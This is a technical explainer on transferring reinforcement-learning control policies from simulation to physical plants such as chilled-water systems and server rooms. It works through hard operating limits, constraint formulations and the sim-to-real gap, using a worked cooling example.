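# Moving control policies from simulation to physical plants with hard operating limits

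## How industrial plants are controlled, and where a learned policy fits

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for equipment. Engineers have long written such rules by hand, and can now also have a computer learn one by practising on a simulation of the equipment. They then connect the learned policy to the real equipment, which they call the plant. A plant can be a building's cooling system, a distillation column or a fusion device. Moving a policy from simulation to plant is difficult because no simulation behaves exactly as the plant does, and the plant has limits it must not cross, such as a maximum temperature or pressure.

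An industrial plant already has layers of conventional control before a learned policy is added. How much good or harm the policy can do depends on where it is placed among those layers.

### The layers of control

Sensors and actuators form the lowest level of a plant's control system. Sensors measure physical properties, and actuators, such as valves, switches and motors, act on the process. A controller connects them by comparing a measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and computing a command for the actuator. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this arrangement a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A household thermostat is a simple example.

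Most industrial loops use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control or PI control, which omits the derivative term. A PI controller adds two corrections to a baseline command. One is proportional to the present error, the difference between setpoint and measurement. The other builds up for as long as the error lasts, so even a small error eventually produces a large correction if it persists. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant, built to test language models as operators, in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. Eight PI loops control the plant, each recalculated once a minute. One holds the column pressure at 1.0 bar by adjusting a cooling-water valve. When the cooling water became 3 °C warmer, this loop opened the valve from about 60% to 69% and kept the pressure within 0.011 bar of its setpoint, so an operator would not have needed to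 act.

The supervisory layer chooses the setpoints. In a modern chemical works, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), an optimizer at the top computes the most economical operating point, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards it, and the feedback loops underneath carry out each decision within seconds. The optimizer typically recalculates only after the plant has settled, and *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this wastes money when disturbances come faster than the plant settles. Many buildings have no optimizer. Their cooling plants follow a "sequence of operations", a set of hand-written rules for when to start each machine and which setpoints to give it.

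Human operators watch all this on screens. They change setpoints, start standby pumps and respond to alarms, which go off when a measurement passes a warning threshold.

An interlock is a separate device that shuts equipment down, or forces it into a safe position, when a measured value crosses a fixed trip point. In the simulated column of Vyas and Mercangöz, operators may set a target pressure of up to 1.12 bar. If the pressure reaches 1.35 bar, an interlock stops the feed, the heating and the steam, opens the cooling water fully and ends production. Engineers often keep interlocks independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

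### Which layer the policy takes over

Learned policies usually go into the supervisory layer. In the best-documented case, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022), DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran a policy at two real sites. Every five minutes, the policy sent new settings to a plant that makes chilled water, such as the number of pumps to run and a target temperature for each chiller between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C). The building's management system checked these settings and could change them before they reached the equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a policy in a similar position that chose setpoints for a factory's energy supply. Its engineers restricted it to certain discrete values, which made operation steadier but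 gave up some of the possible savings.

Some policies act at a lower level of the control system and set the actuators directly. The policy in *From Data to Valves* (2026) sets the valves of heating and cooling units, also every five minutes, and in a fusion device a policy may drive the magnet coils.

The difference matters for safety because when a policy only chooses setpoints, the feedback loops below it keep correcting disturbances between its decisions, as the pressure loop did with the warm cooling water. A policy that moves the valve itself has to make those corrections too, and if it is badly wrong about how the valve affects the temperature, no lower loop will correct the resulting error.

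Setpoint control still does not guarantee safety. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the feedback loops produce a request, the supervisor may alter it, any active interlock overrides both, and the physical equipment then responds as far as it can. For example, a faulty vent may deliver only a fifth of the flow when an interlock orders it to open fully. They also warn that a setpoint's permitted range limits what a supervisor may request but does not ensure that the plant stays safe on the way to that setpoint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about electricity grids, where forbidden commands are easy to rule out but the system's state is hard to keep within bounds because it depends on how the system reacts.

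Regulators' advice is more cautious than much of this practice. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which lists uses of AI at each control layer. Most of these uses are detecting faults, predicting maintenance and advising operators. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. A policy that issues setpoints every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. A person could approve each one, but that would remove most of the automation.

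### Reinforcement learning and its established rival

The usual way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error. The state is the information the policy has about the plant at a given moment, the action is the command it outputs, and the reward is a number that scores what happens next. For Luo and colleagues, the state was 50 readings of temperatures, flows and equipment status, the action was a list of 12 settings, and the reward was the negative of the energy used over the next five minutes, so that using less energy meant more reward.

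Training repeats one cycle. The policy gives a command, the plant or simulator moves to a new state, a reward comes back, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that commands which led to high reward become more likely. What counts is the reward summed over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the sum includes later rewards, a policy can learn to accept a lower reward now for higher rewards later, such as by cooling a building before a hot afternoon. The learned policy also covers every situation that might arise. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, stress that the goal of RL is a mapping from states to commands, rather than one good sequence of commands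 worked out in advance.

Trial and error needs many trials. A million steps is not a large number in RL, but at one decision every five minutes, it would take nine and a half years on a real plant. Many of the early trials would also be bad. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) list the reasons most controller design happens in virtual environments: the cost of tens of thousands of physical runs, wear on the machinery, and safety.

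Industry already has a strong method for the same job, model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast the effects of various command sequences over the next minutes or hours, and it picks the best sequence that keeps the forecast within the limits. It then applies only the first command, takes a new measurement and starts again. Engineers write the limits directly into the optimization, where they can inspect them.

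In Su and colleagues' comparison, optimization on a model has theoretical guarantees and is easy to interpret, but it needs heavy computation while the plant is running and performs worse when the model is wrong. A trained policy responds almost instantly and copes better with conditions that are hard to model, but its guarantees, if any, depend on how it was trained. Luo and colleagues preferred RL because MPC would have required someone to build, validate and maintain a detailed physical model of every building. That argument is strong in their case because their policy learned from the plant's own data. It is much weaker for a policy that learns in a simulator, since somebody has to build the simulator.

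RL and MPC can also work together. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which an RL policy sets the economic schedule and an MPC controller beneath it keeps the plant within its constraints.

### What a policy can learn from

"Trained in simulation" covers several kinds of training, which differ most in what happens when the policy tries a command that nobody has tried on the plant.

| Source | What it consists of | What an untried command produces |
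|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Equations for heat, flow and machinery | An answer as good as the equations and their parameters |
| Digital twin | A simulator that live data keeps in step with one particular plant | The same, with more recent parameters |
| Fitted model (surrogate) | A neural network or other function fitted to operating data | An extrapolation, possibly wrong and with no warning |
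| Plain records | Logged states, commands and results | Nothing, since the log holds no such case |

Actual projects mix these approaches. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a policy for a factory's compressed air system that learned entirely in a simulator, with parameters taken from measurements in the factory. The simulator in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* combines models of the physical components with the existing supervisory and local control logic. It needs that logic because a policy that sends setpoints acts on the plant through the control loops beneath it, and a simulator without those loops would respond differently from the plant. The project in *From Data to Valves* began with a surrogate and later replaced it with the site's recorded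 data, on the reasoning that records are always right about what caused what. That is true only for the commands the records contain. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and worked from records throughout, adding to them each day as the policy ran.

### A cooled server room

A server room with one cooling system is small enough to work through by hand. Let T be the room temperature in °C, Q the heat that the servers give off in kW, and u the cooling command in kW. Every five minutes the temperature changes like this:

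T(next) = T + 0.02 × Q − b × u

The usual heat load is 100 kW. The cooling command can be anything from 0 to 120 kW, and fans and valves with their own control loops carry it out. The temperature limit is 27 °C. The parameter b is how strongly the room responds to each kilowatt of commanded cooling. In the simulator, b = 0.02, so each kilowatt of cooling cancels exactly one kilowatt of heat. The equation ignores heat lost through the walls.

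With the usual load, a command of 100 kW holds the temperature steady. Full cooling lowers it by 0.4 °C per step. With the cooling off, the temperature rises by 2 °C per step, so a room at 25 °C reaches the limit in five minutes and 29 °C in ten.

In RL terms, the state is the temperature and the heat load, the action is u, and a natural reward is the negative of the energy used. With that reward alone, the best policy is to keep the cooling off permanently. The limit therefore has to be added as a separate constraint.

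Keeping the room at or below 27 °C takes some foresight. Suppose the room is at 26.6 °C and the load will be 100 kW for the next five minutes, then 130 kW for a quarter of an hour while a large computing job runs. The cooling system cannot remove 130 kW, so even at full power the room will warm by 0.2 °C per five-minute step, or 0.6 °C over the whole job. A controller that holds the temperature steady until the job starts will end at 27.2 °C. To stay within the limit, the room must be at 26.4 °C or cooler when the job begins, so the controller must command at least 110 kW of cooling now, even though the room is not yet too warm. An MPC controller with this forecast would compute that command at the current step. An RL policy that receives the same forecast as part of its state could learn to act the same way from enough simulated afternoons that include such jobs.

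Both would rely on b = 0.02. If the real cooling system delivers less than the simulated one, 110 kW is too little, and more training in the same simulator will not reveal the problem. Xu and Tran saw this kind of failure in the laboratory. They trained a controller on an oversimplified model of a pendulum that a motorized cart has to keep upright, and it performed well in simulation but failed on the physical apparatus. A good record in the simulator is therefore evidence about the plant only as far as the two agree, and giving a policy authority over a plant it has never run on needs further justification.

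## What a hard operating limit is

A hard operating limit is a bound on a physical quantity that must hold at every moment, not just on average. In the server room, the air temperature must not exceed 27 °C, so a single reading of 27.1 °C breaks the limit, however cool the room was for the rest of the year.

An operating limit is hard when the plant's owner forbids anyone to plan on breaching it or to accept a breach in return for a lower energy bill. A breach is still possible, because any protective device can fail.

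### Comfort bands, alarms and trip points

A hard limit is easy to confuse with other numbers that usually sit close to it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, gives the example of a tank 20 m high that fills at up to 20 m³ a minute. The hard limit is 20 m, because fuel escapes above that level. The trip that stops the filling needs two minutes to work, and the level can rise by 0.08 m in that time, so the trip point is 19.92 m. The group allows five minutes for an operator to respond to the alarm, during which the level can rise another 0.2 m, so the alarm is set at 19.72 m. In a second example, the group allows five more minutes for the ordinary control system to end the transfer, which in this tank would mean a normal fill level of 19.52 m.

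The tank itself determines only the 20 m limit. The other levels depend on how fast the fuel can rise and how long each response takes, so a bigger pump would lower all of them without changing the limit.

US law puts a reactor's limits in the same order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* define safety limits as those that protect the physical barriers that guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. Automatic protection must act early enough to correct the problem before the plant reaches such a limit. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without permission from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The value of the limit comes from the safety analysis. In an example the NRC gives, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi (about 91 bar), which then becomes the limit in the licence.

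Unlike a trip, an alarm relies on a person to act. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) repeats the International Society of Automation's definition of an alarm as a signal to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. The fuel storage report does not let engineers assume that an ordinary alarm fails less than one time in ten.

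A comfort band is the range in which people or equipment do best. Leaving it causes problems, such as complaints from office workers, but no immediate damage.

The calculation used for the tank also applies to the server room, where the temperature rises by 0.4 °C a minute with the cooling off and the usual load. To keep the room within its 27 °C limit, a trip that shuts the servers down within 30 seconds would have to act at 26.8 °C. An alarm that gives an operator five minutes before the trip would have to go off at 24.8 °C, but the room normally runs at 25 °C, so the alarm would sound constantly. An alarm set higher would still help with slower faults, but only the trip is fast enough if the cooling fails completely. A policy trained to save energy by running the room as warm as allowed would keep setting off the trip if its limit in training were 27 °C rather than 26.8 °C.

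### Limits on commands and limits on measurements

The cooling command must lie between 0 and 120 kW. One line of code can guarantee this by limiting the output of the policy's neural network, for example by cutting 130 kW to 120 kW. The policy influences the temperature but doesn't set it directly, so checking a command against the 27 °C limit requires predicting the resulting temperature. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit explicit if a formula can check it directly, and implicit if the system is too complex for that and a learned model must check it.

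With a model that can be trusted, a measurement limit turns into a command limit. In the room's equation, keeping the next temperature at or below 27 °C means

u ≥ (T + 0.02 × Q − 27) / b

At 26.6 °C, with a load of 100 kW and b = 0.02, the command must be at least 80 kW. If each commanded kilowatt provides a tenth less cooling than the simulator assumes, an 80 kW command leaves the room at 27.16 °C. Even with an exact b, the inequality covers only the next step, so a controller that relied on it alone would not start extra cooling before the 130 kW computing job.

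Luo and colleagues made the same distinction in the buildings they controlled. In their simple examples, a command limit caps a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F, and a measurement limit requires a sensor's highest reading over the coming minutes to stay at or below 45 °F. They guaranteed compliance with the command limits, but could promise compliance with the measurement limits only if their prediction model was right, partly because the weather is random.

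Code can enforce some rules that still require a forecast. The chillers in those buildings were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. A timer can enforce this, but once a chiller is off, the plant has to run without it for two hours, so the decision to switch it off depends on a two-hour forecast of the load. The learned model forecast only 15 minutes ahead, and Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision.

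### Three ways to state the limit

Researchers have turned "stay within the limit" into several mathematical conditions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven, three of which matter most here. Let Tₖ be the room temperature at step k of a 288-step day.

- Every step: Tₖ ≤ 27 for every k, with probability 1
- Chance constraint: P(Tₖ ≤ 27 for all k from 1 to 288) ≥ 1 − δ
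- Expected cost: E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₈₈] ≤ d

P is probability, and δ is the accepted risk of any breach during a day. E is the average over many possible days, the cost cₖ is 1 if the room is above 27 °C at step k and 0 otherwise, and d is the budget. The expected-cost version belongs to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of RL with limits. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward, which lets existing training algorithms handle both.

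Suppose the room's owner accepts breaches in 1% of steps on average, so that d = 2.88 steps a day. Policy A keeps the room cool on 99 days out of 100 and overheats it for all 288 steps of the other day. That averages 2.88 breaches a day, which is within the budget. Policy B lets the room reach 27.1 °C for a single step every afternoon.

| Version | Policy A: one whole day in 100 | Policy B: one step every day |
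|---|---|---|
| Every step | Fails | Fails |
| Chance constraint, δ = 0.01 | Passes | Fails |
| Expected cost, d = 2.88 | Passes | Passes |

The chance constraint rejects the policy that does little harm and accepts the one that could ruin the servers, because it limits only the probability of a bad day, regardless of severity. A smaller δ would exclude policy A as well, but the right value depends on the period it covers. If days are independent, a 1% daily risk leaves only a 2.6% probability of a year without a bad day. To be 99% sure of such a year, the owner would have to hold the daily risk to about 1 in 36,000.

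A small enough cost budget also enforces a chance constraint. The probability that at least one step breaks the limit is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, which is the expected number of breaches. A budget of d = δ is therefore sufficient, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows. For δ = 0.01, this budget is 0.01 steps a day, 288 times smaller than the one above. The two conditions are still not equivalent, because policy A meets the chance constraint but exceeds the small budget by a factor of 288.

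Discounting can loosen the budget without anyone noticing. Many algorithms give later costs less weight, as they do with rewards. With γ = 0.99, a breach in the last step of the day counts for less than 6% of a breach in the first. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in practice and calculated how much smaller the budget must be to make up for it.

### A reactor vessel, a server room and an office

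For a reactor vessel, the limit must hold at every step, because one excursion can do permanent damage even if the average over many days is well within the limit. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applies an equally strict standard to data centre cooling. It requires temperatures and pressures to stay below their thresholds at all times, and considers methods that satisfy a limit only in expectation unsuitable.

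Enforcing a limit more strictly usually lowers reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out. If the 130 kW computing job in the server room could start without notice, a controller bound by the every-step version would always have to keep the room at or below 26.4 °C, and the operator would pay for that cooling even on days when no job came.

Server inlet air, the air that the machines draw in, probably needs a less strict limit than Dalal and colleagues wanted. ASHRAE (2015), the engineering society whose guidelines most data centres follow, distinguishes a recommended range, which makers advise for reliability and low power use, from a wider allowable range in which the equipment is designed to function. According to DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE thermal guidelines*, the recommended range leaves a buffer for short excursions into the allowable one, for example when the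 cooling fails. Many server rooms take their 27 °C limit from the top of the recommended range. In such a room the hard limit is higher, and the air may briefly exceed 27 °C. The running example treats 27 °C as a hard limit to keep the arithmetic simple.

Once brief crossings are acceptable, their duration and size matter as well as their frequency. The 0-or-1 cost records neither. A day at 27.1 °C and a day at 45 °C both score 288. Summing degree-minutes above the limit is better but can still mislead. A day at 27.1 °C comes to 144 degree-minutes and half an hour at 32 °C comes to 150, although the effect on the servers may be quite different. Two separate rules are safer, such as never above 30 °C and never above 27 °C for more than 15 minutes at a stretch.

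Both of those are every-step limits as long as the controller keeps a timer. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that a cap on the actual total cost of an episode is equivalent to a limit at each step on the remaining budget. An owner who allows three warm steps a day can have the controller count down from three and allow no more once the count reaches zero. This keeps every day within the cap, which a limit on expected cost does not guarantee.

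Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, also wanted a bound that holds in each episode, and used data centre cooling as one of their examples. They compare the policy with a controller that people already trust:

J ≤ (1 + λ) × J′ + h × b′

J is the policy's total cost up to step h, J′ is what the trusted controller's total would have been, and λ and b′ set how much worse the policy may be. The inequality must hold at every step of every episode, so good days cannot make up for a disastrous one. It also allows the policy to repeat the trusted controller's faults, such as running the room hot. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance how sharply the temperature and the cost can react to a command.

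The expected-cost version is adequate for an office, because fifteen minutes of stuffy air harms nobody and the occupants care about roughly the average. But even then, someone has to decide how much discomfort a saved kilowatt-hour is worth. Luo and colleagues found that small violations of the measurement limits were acceptable in their two buildings, but they had great difficulty getting anyone to name a specific penalty for those violations.

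### Getting the limits onto paper

For those two buildings, Luo and colleagues, Trane and the facility managers drew up 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every problem situation in advance, let alone express them as inequalities.

Some limits were complicated. One capped a temperature using nested minimums and maximums over six quantities, some of them sensor readings and others values that the managers had chosen and might change. The formula starts with a target that changes linearly with another reading, but only between two fixed values. It then adds 3 degrees and applies a separate ceiling to the result. With invented numbers, the target might fall from 50 to 42 °F as the reading climbs from 60 to 80 °F. At a reading of 70 °F, the target is 46 °F and the limit is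 49 °F. At 60 °F, the limit would be 53 °F, but the ceiling of 52 °F applies instead.

Limits that made sense individually could also conflict. In some control cycles the policy produced no command because every candidate broke at least one limit, and the engineers had to trace which limits were incompatible. A single added limit can cause this. If the server room's owner capped cooling at 70 kW overnight to reduce noise, then at 26.6 °C and the usual load, no command would satisfy both the cap and the temperature limit, because the latter requires 80 kW of cooling.

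Other limits were too tight. Luo and colleagues regularly compared the policy's decisions with those of the old rule-based controller, and several times found that the old controller had done things the policy was forbidden to do. The old controller also broke some of the measurement limits, about as often as the policy did. The team worked with Trane to relax such limits. This was reasonable, but a count of violations from a project like this depends partly on where people set the limits.

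A software limit also applies to a sensor's reading, which may differ from the physical quantity. The engineers found sensors whose units did not match the constants in the limits. In one building, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The policy learned to request 47 °F from the chiller, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F and met the limit as written. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2 °F too warm while every record showed that the limit was met.

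## The gap between simulator and plant

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a simulator and a plant respond to the same commands. Careful tuning shrinks the gap but does not remove it. In *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*, Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) tuned a simulator to data from a two-storey building of 68,000 square feet (about 6,300 m²) with 127 devices. The simulated temperatures still drifted just over half a degree Celsius from the real ones over six hours. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error that large would use up the whole margin in a server room that runs at 26.5 °C with a limit of 27 °C.

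Most research on learned building controllers tests them only in simulation, so it never measures the gap. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had applied their controllers in real buildings.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest source of the gap is a wrong parameter in an otherwise correct equation. Some parameters come from data sheets and others from rough measurements, and either kind can be inaccurate. In Xu and Tran's pendulum experiments, the friction coefficients were estimates. A motor constant supplied by the manufacturer was also uncertain, and it had the second-largest influence on one controller's behavior.

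A parameter can also start out accurate and become wrong later. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on heat-transfer surfaces. This fouling reduces a chiller's capacity over months to years. Cleaning restores efficiency immediately, so the gap between simulator and plant can suddenly widen or narrow.

Sometimes the equation itself lacks a term. The simplified model behind Xu and Tran's failed pendulum controller left out friction, among other things. The cart ran off its track in two of five laboratory runs, the pendulum fell in a third, and in the other two the pendulum stayed up while the cart shook back and forth. A controller trained on the detailed model kept the pendulum upright even when someone tapped it. Xu and Tran had little warning of this difference from simulation, where the poor controller still balanced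 the pendulum on the detailed model and the cart swung only slightly past its permitted 0.2 m.

Delay is easy to leave out of a simulator, which can read a temperature and apply the new command in the same instant. Luo and colleagues' system had up to a minute to turn fresh readings into a command. With the cooling off, the server room warms by 0.4 °C a minute, so a one-minute-old reading can be 0.4 °C too low.

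Sensors also drift. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors slowly drifted from their calibrated values, and that the readings jumped when someone recalibrated them, although the water temperature had not changed. Training with perfect simulated sensors does not expose a policy to either effect.

The load on the plant may also change. Demand in Google's data centres was fairly stable, whereas demand in the commercial buildings varied with the number of people inside. In the server room, adding 20 kW of new machines would bring the usual load to 120 kW, which the cooling can only just match at full power. If the simulated load never went above 100 kW, the policy would not have learned how to handle the higher load.

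Finally, the equipment may not receive the command that the policy sent. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, one cause was the management system's safety checks. Engineers also made several changes during the experiments to the software that passed commands to the equipment. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial on a heat pump in an occupied house, lists mismatches between the modelled and the true commands and readings among the main difficulties with RL.

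### Why training tends to find the errors

Training selects policies for high simulated reward, and one way to get a high simulated reward is to use commands that score better in the simulator than on the plant. The simulator's errors therefore matter more than they would if they affected good and bad policies equally.

Suppose two ways of running the pumps both use 100 kWh a day on the real plant, but the simulator predicts 95 kWh for one and 105 for the other. Although the errors average zero, training picks the first, and the engineers expect a saving of 5 kWh that does not exist. The overestimate does no harm here because the policy avoids that option.

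More options make the problem worse. Luo and colleagues' system sampled 100,000 possible commands at each decision and discarded those it predicted would break a limit. Unless it was exploring, it then chose the command with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty. If all 100,000 commands were equally good and each prediction had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1%, the chosen command would look more than 4% better than it really was without the penalty. Similar commands tend to share the same error, so the true effect would be smaller but in the same direction. RL in a simulator searches in this way over millions of steps.

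The same problem occurs with operating limits. If the simulator underestimates the temperature after certain commands, training will favor those commands because they save energy without exceeding the temperature limit in simulation.

Policies that save energy are especially vulnerable to such errors, because cooling uses energy and staying well below a limit earns no reward. The chilled-water policy that brought a sensor to exactly its 45 °F limit was acting in line with its reward. A hand-written rule that keeps the server room at 25 °C wastes some energy but leaves time to react. If the cooling delivers 10% less than commanded, a fixed command of 100 kW lets the room warm by 0.2 °C every five minutes. The room then takes 50 minutes to reach its 27 °C limit from 25 °C, but only two and a half minutes from 26.9 °C. An energy-saving policy therefore gets part of its savings by reducing the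 margin that used to absorb unmodelled errors.

### A fouled cooling coil

Suppose dirt has built up on the server room's cooling coil, so that b is 0.018 instead of the simulator's 0.02. The room starts at 26.5 °C with the usual load of 100 kW. In the simulator, a fixed command of 100 kW holds that temperature. On the plant, the heat adds 2 °C per step and the cooling removes only 1.8 °C, so the temperature rises to 26.7, 26.9 and then 27.1 °C, passing the limit on the third step.

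A policy that responds to the temperature does better. Take the rule

u = 100 + K × (T − 26.5)

where K is the extra cooling, in kW, for each degree above 26.5 °C. The room settles when the cooling matches the heat, which requires 0.018 × u = 2, or u = 111.1 kW. The rule only commands the extra 11.1 kW once the room is 11.1/K degrees too warm.

| Policy | In the simulator | Plant after 15 minutes | Plant in the long run |
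|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 100 kW | 26.5 °C | 27.1 °C | Keeps rising |
| Feedback, K = 20 | 26.5 °C | 26.91 °C | 27.06 °C |
| Feedback, K = 50 | 26.5 °C | 26.72 °C | 26.72 °C |

Feedback compensates for most of the error in both cases, but with K = 20 the room still crosses the limit after half an hour and stays above it. There is no reason to prefer K = 50 in the simulator, because when the simulated room starts at 26.5 °C and stays there, all three policies send the same 100 kW and get the same reward.

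A high K also has risks. With K = 50, a sensor error of 0.2 °C changes the command by 10 kW. Delay is worse. If the policy receives each temperature ten minutes late, its first three commands are all 100 kW, and the room reaches 27.1 °C on the third step, just as it did without feedback. The delayed corrections then overshoot, and the room crosses the limit again.

A PI controller would eventually bring the room back to 26.5 °C because its correction accumulates for as long as the error persists. A policy that receives only the current temperature and load cannot do this because it has no record of how long the room has been too warm. Engineers can add past readings and commands to the policy's state, but the policy will learn to use them only if the simulated plants differ from one another, which is one reason to train on many simulators.

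No feedback rule can command more than 120 kW. With the fouled coil, full power cools the room by only 0.16 °C per step under the usual load, instead of 0.4 °C. During the 130 kW computing job, the room warms by 0.44 °C per step even at full power, or 1.32 °C over the quarter of an hour. To stay within the limit, the room must be at 25.68 °C or cooler when the job begins, compared with 26.4 °C in the simulator. A policy that learned to pre-cool only to 26.4 °C will break the limit however strongly it reacts afterwards.

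### A bound on the real cost

It would be useful to know in advance how much worse a policy can do on the plant than in the simulator. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version of a standard bound for a CMDP:

J ≤ J_sim + c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γ × ε/(1 − γ))

J is the policy's expected total cost on the plant, J_sim is the same total in the simulator, c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor for later costs. The initial-state gap ε₀ is the difference between the plant's and the simulator's probability distributions over starting states. The dynamics gap ε is the difference between their distributions over the states that follow the same command, averaged over the situations the policy meets in the simulator. Both gaps range from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

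The derivation starts with the worst case, in which every step costs c_max and the discounted total is M = c_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1 − γ). An initial-state gap of ε₀ means that a share ε₀ of the probability is on the wrong starting states. Moving it to the right ones changes the expected cost by at most M × ε₀.

The bound for the dynamics uses a run that begins in the simulator and switches to the plant after k steps. Switching one step later replaces one real transition with a simulated one. By the same reasoning, this changes the expected cost by at most M times the gap at that step, discounted by γᵏ⁺¹ because the effect starts at the next step. Moving the switch from the beginning of the run to the end replaces every transition in turn, so the changes add up to at most M × (γε + γ²ε + …) = M × γε/(1 − γ).

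With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, no initial-state gap and a dynamics gap of 1%, M is 100 and the allowance for the gap is 100 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01 = 99. A policy that never broke the limit in simulation could therefore have a real cost of up to 99. A policy that breaks the limit at every step has a cost of 100, so the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing the allowance to 1 would require a dynamics gap of about 0.01%.

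Better algebra would not help much, because a small dynamics gap can produce a large expected cost when one bad transition affects every later step. Suppose the plant has a 1% chance at each step of a fault that the simulator lacks, and that after the fault the temperature stays above the limit permanently. The dynamics gap is then 1%, and the expected cost is about 50.

The bound's measure of the gap is also unhelpful for the fouled coil. From 26.5 °C, the simulator predicts exactly 26.5 °C for the next step, but the plant goes to exactly 26.7 °C. Because the two temperatures differ, the dynamics gap is 1, its maximum. It would still be 1 if they differed by only a thousandth of a degree.

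As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a bound that takes the size of the error into account. For a single simulator it reads:

J ≤ J_sim + γ × L × W/(1 − γ)

W is the average distance between the simulated and the real next state, which is 0.2 °C here. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per degree of difference in the present temperature. The cost here is the number of degrees above 26.5 °C, so the simulated cost is zero. With K = 50 and the fouled coil, any difference in temperature shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step, so L = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.1), or about 1.11. The allowance is then 99 × 1.11 × 0.2, or about 22. Dividing this by 100, the sum of the discount weights, gives an average of 0.22 °C above 26.5 °C, which matches the 26.72 °C at which the real room settles. With the fixed command, differences never shrink, so L is 100 and the bound allows an average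 of 19.8 °C above 26.5 °C.

This bound is useful because it accounts for feedback, but it limits only an average, and a hard limit requires a bound that holds at every step. For K = 50, each step adds an error of at most 0.2 °C and keeps a tenth of the previous error, so the total never exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22 °C. This argument requires a maximum one-step error, in degrees, over every situation the policy might meet, and a proof that feedback on the real plant shrinks errors faster than new ones arrive.

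As and colleagues acknowledge that W and L are unknown in advance and that estimating them takes data from the real system. Their training method replaces the unknown terms with a penalty based on how much a set of randomized simulators disagree. Tangri and Calliess do not rely on their bound for safety either. They use plant data to decide whether to deploy a policy. They also point out that the gap reduces the safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic. A simulator with b = 0.016 would be as wrong as the one with b = 0.02, but its error would leave the room too cold.

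### Deliberately wrong models of a real house

Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard tested how much simulator error a heating controller tolerates in practice, as Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory describes in *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025). They built four models of the same test house in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, and gave them different insulation and air leakage. The models' heat loss coefficients, which measure how quickly a house loses heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, were roughly 30% apart. Kerr and Howard trained RL controllers on these models, then ran the controllers in simulation and in the real house.

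All the controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint in both settings, although they had learned different strategies. The real house also had more thermal mass than the models assumed, so it stored more heat and its temperature responded at a different speed, but this did not harm temperature control. Kerr and Howard concluded that reasonable assumptions about a building can be enough for basic temperature control, without precise calibration.

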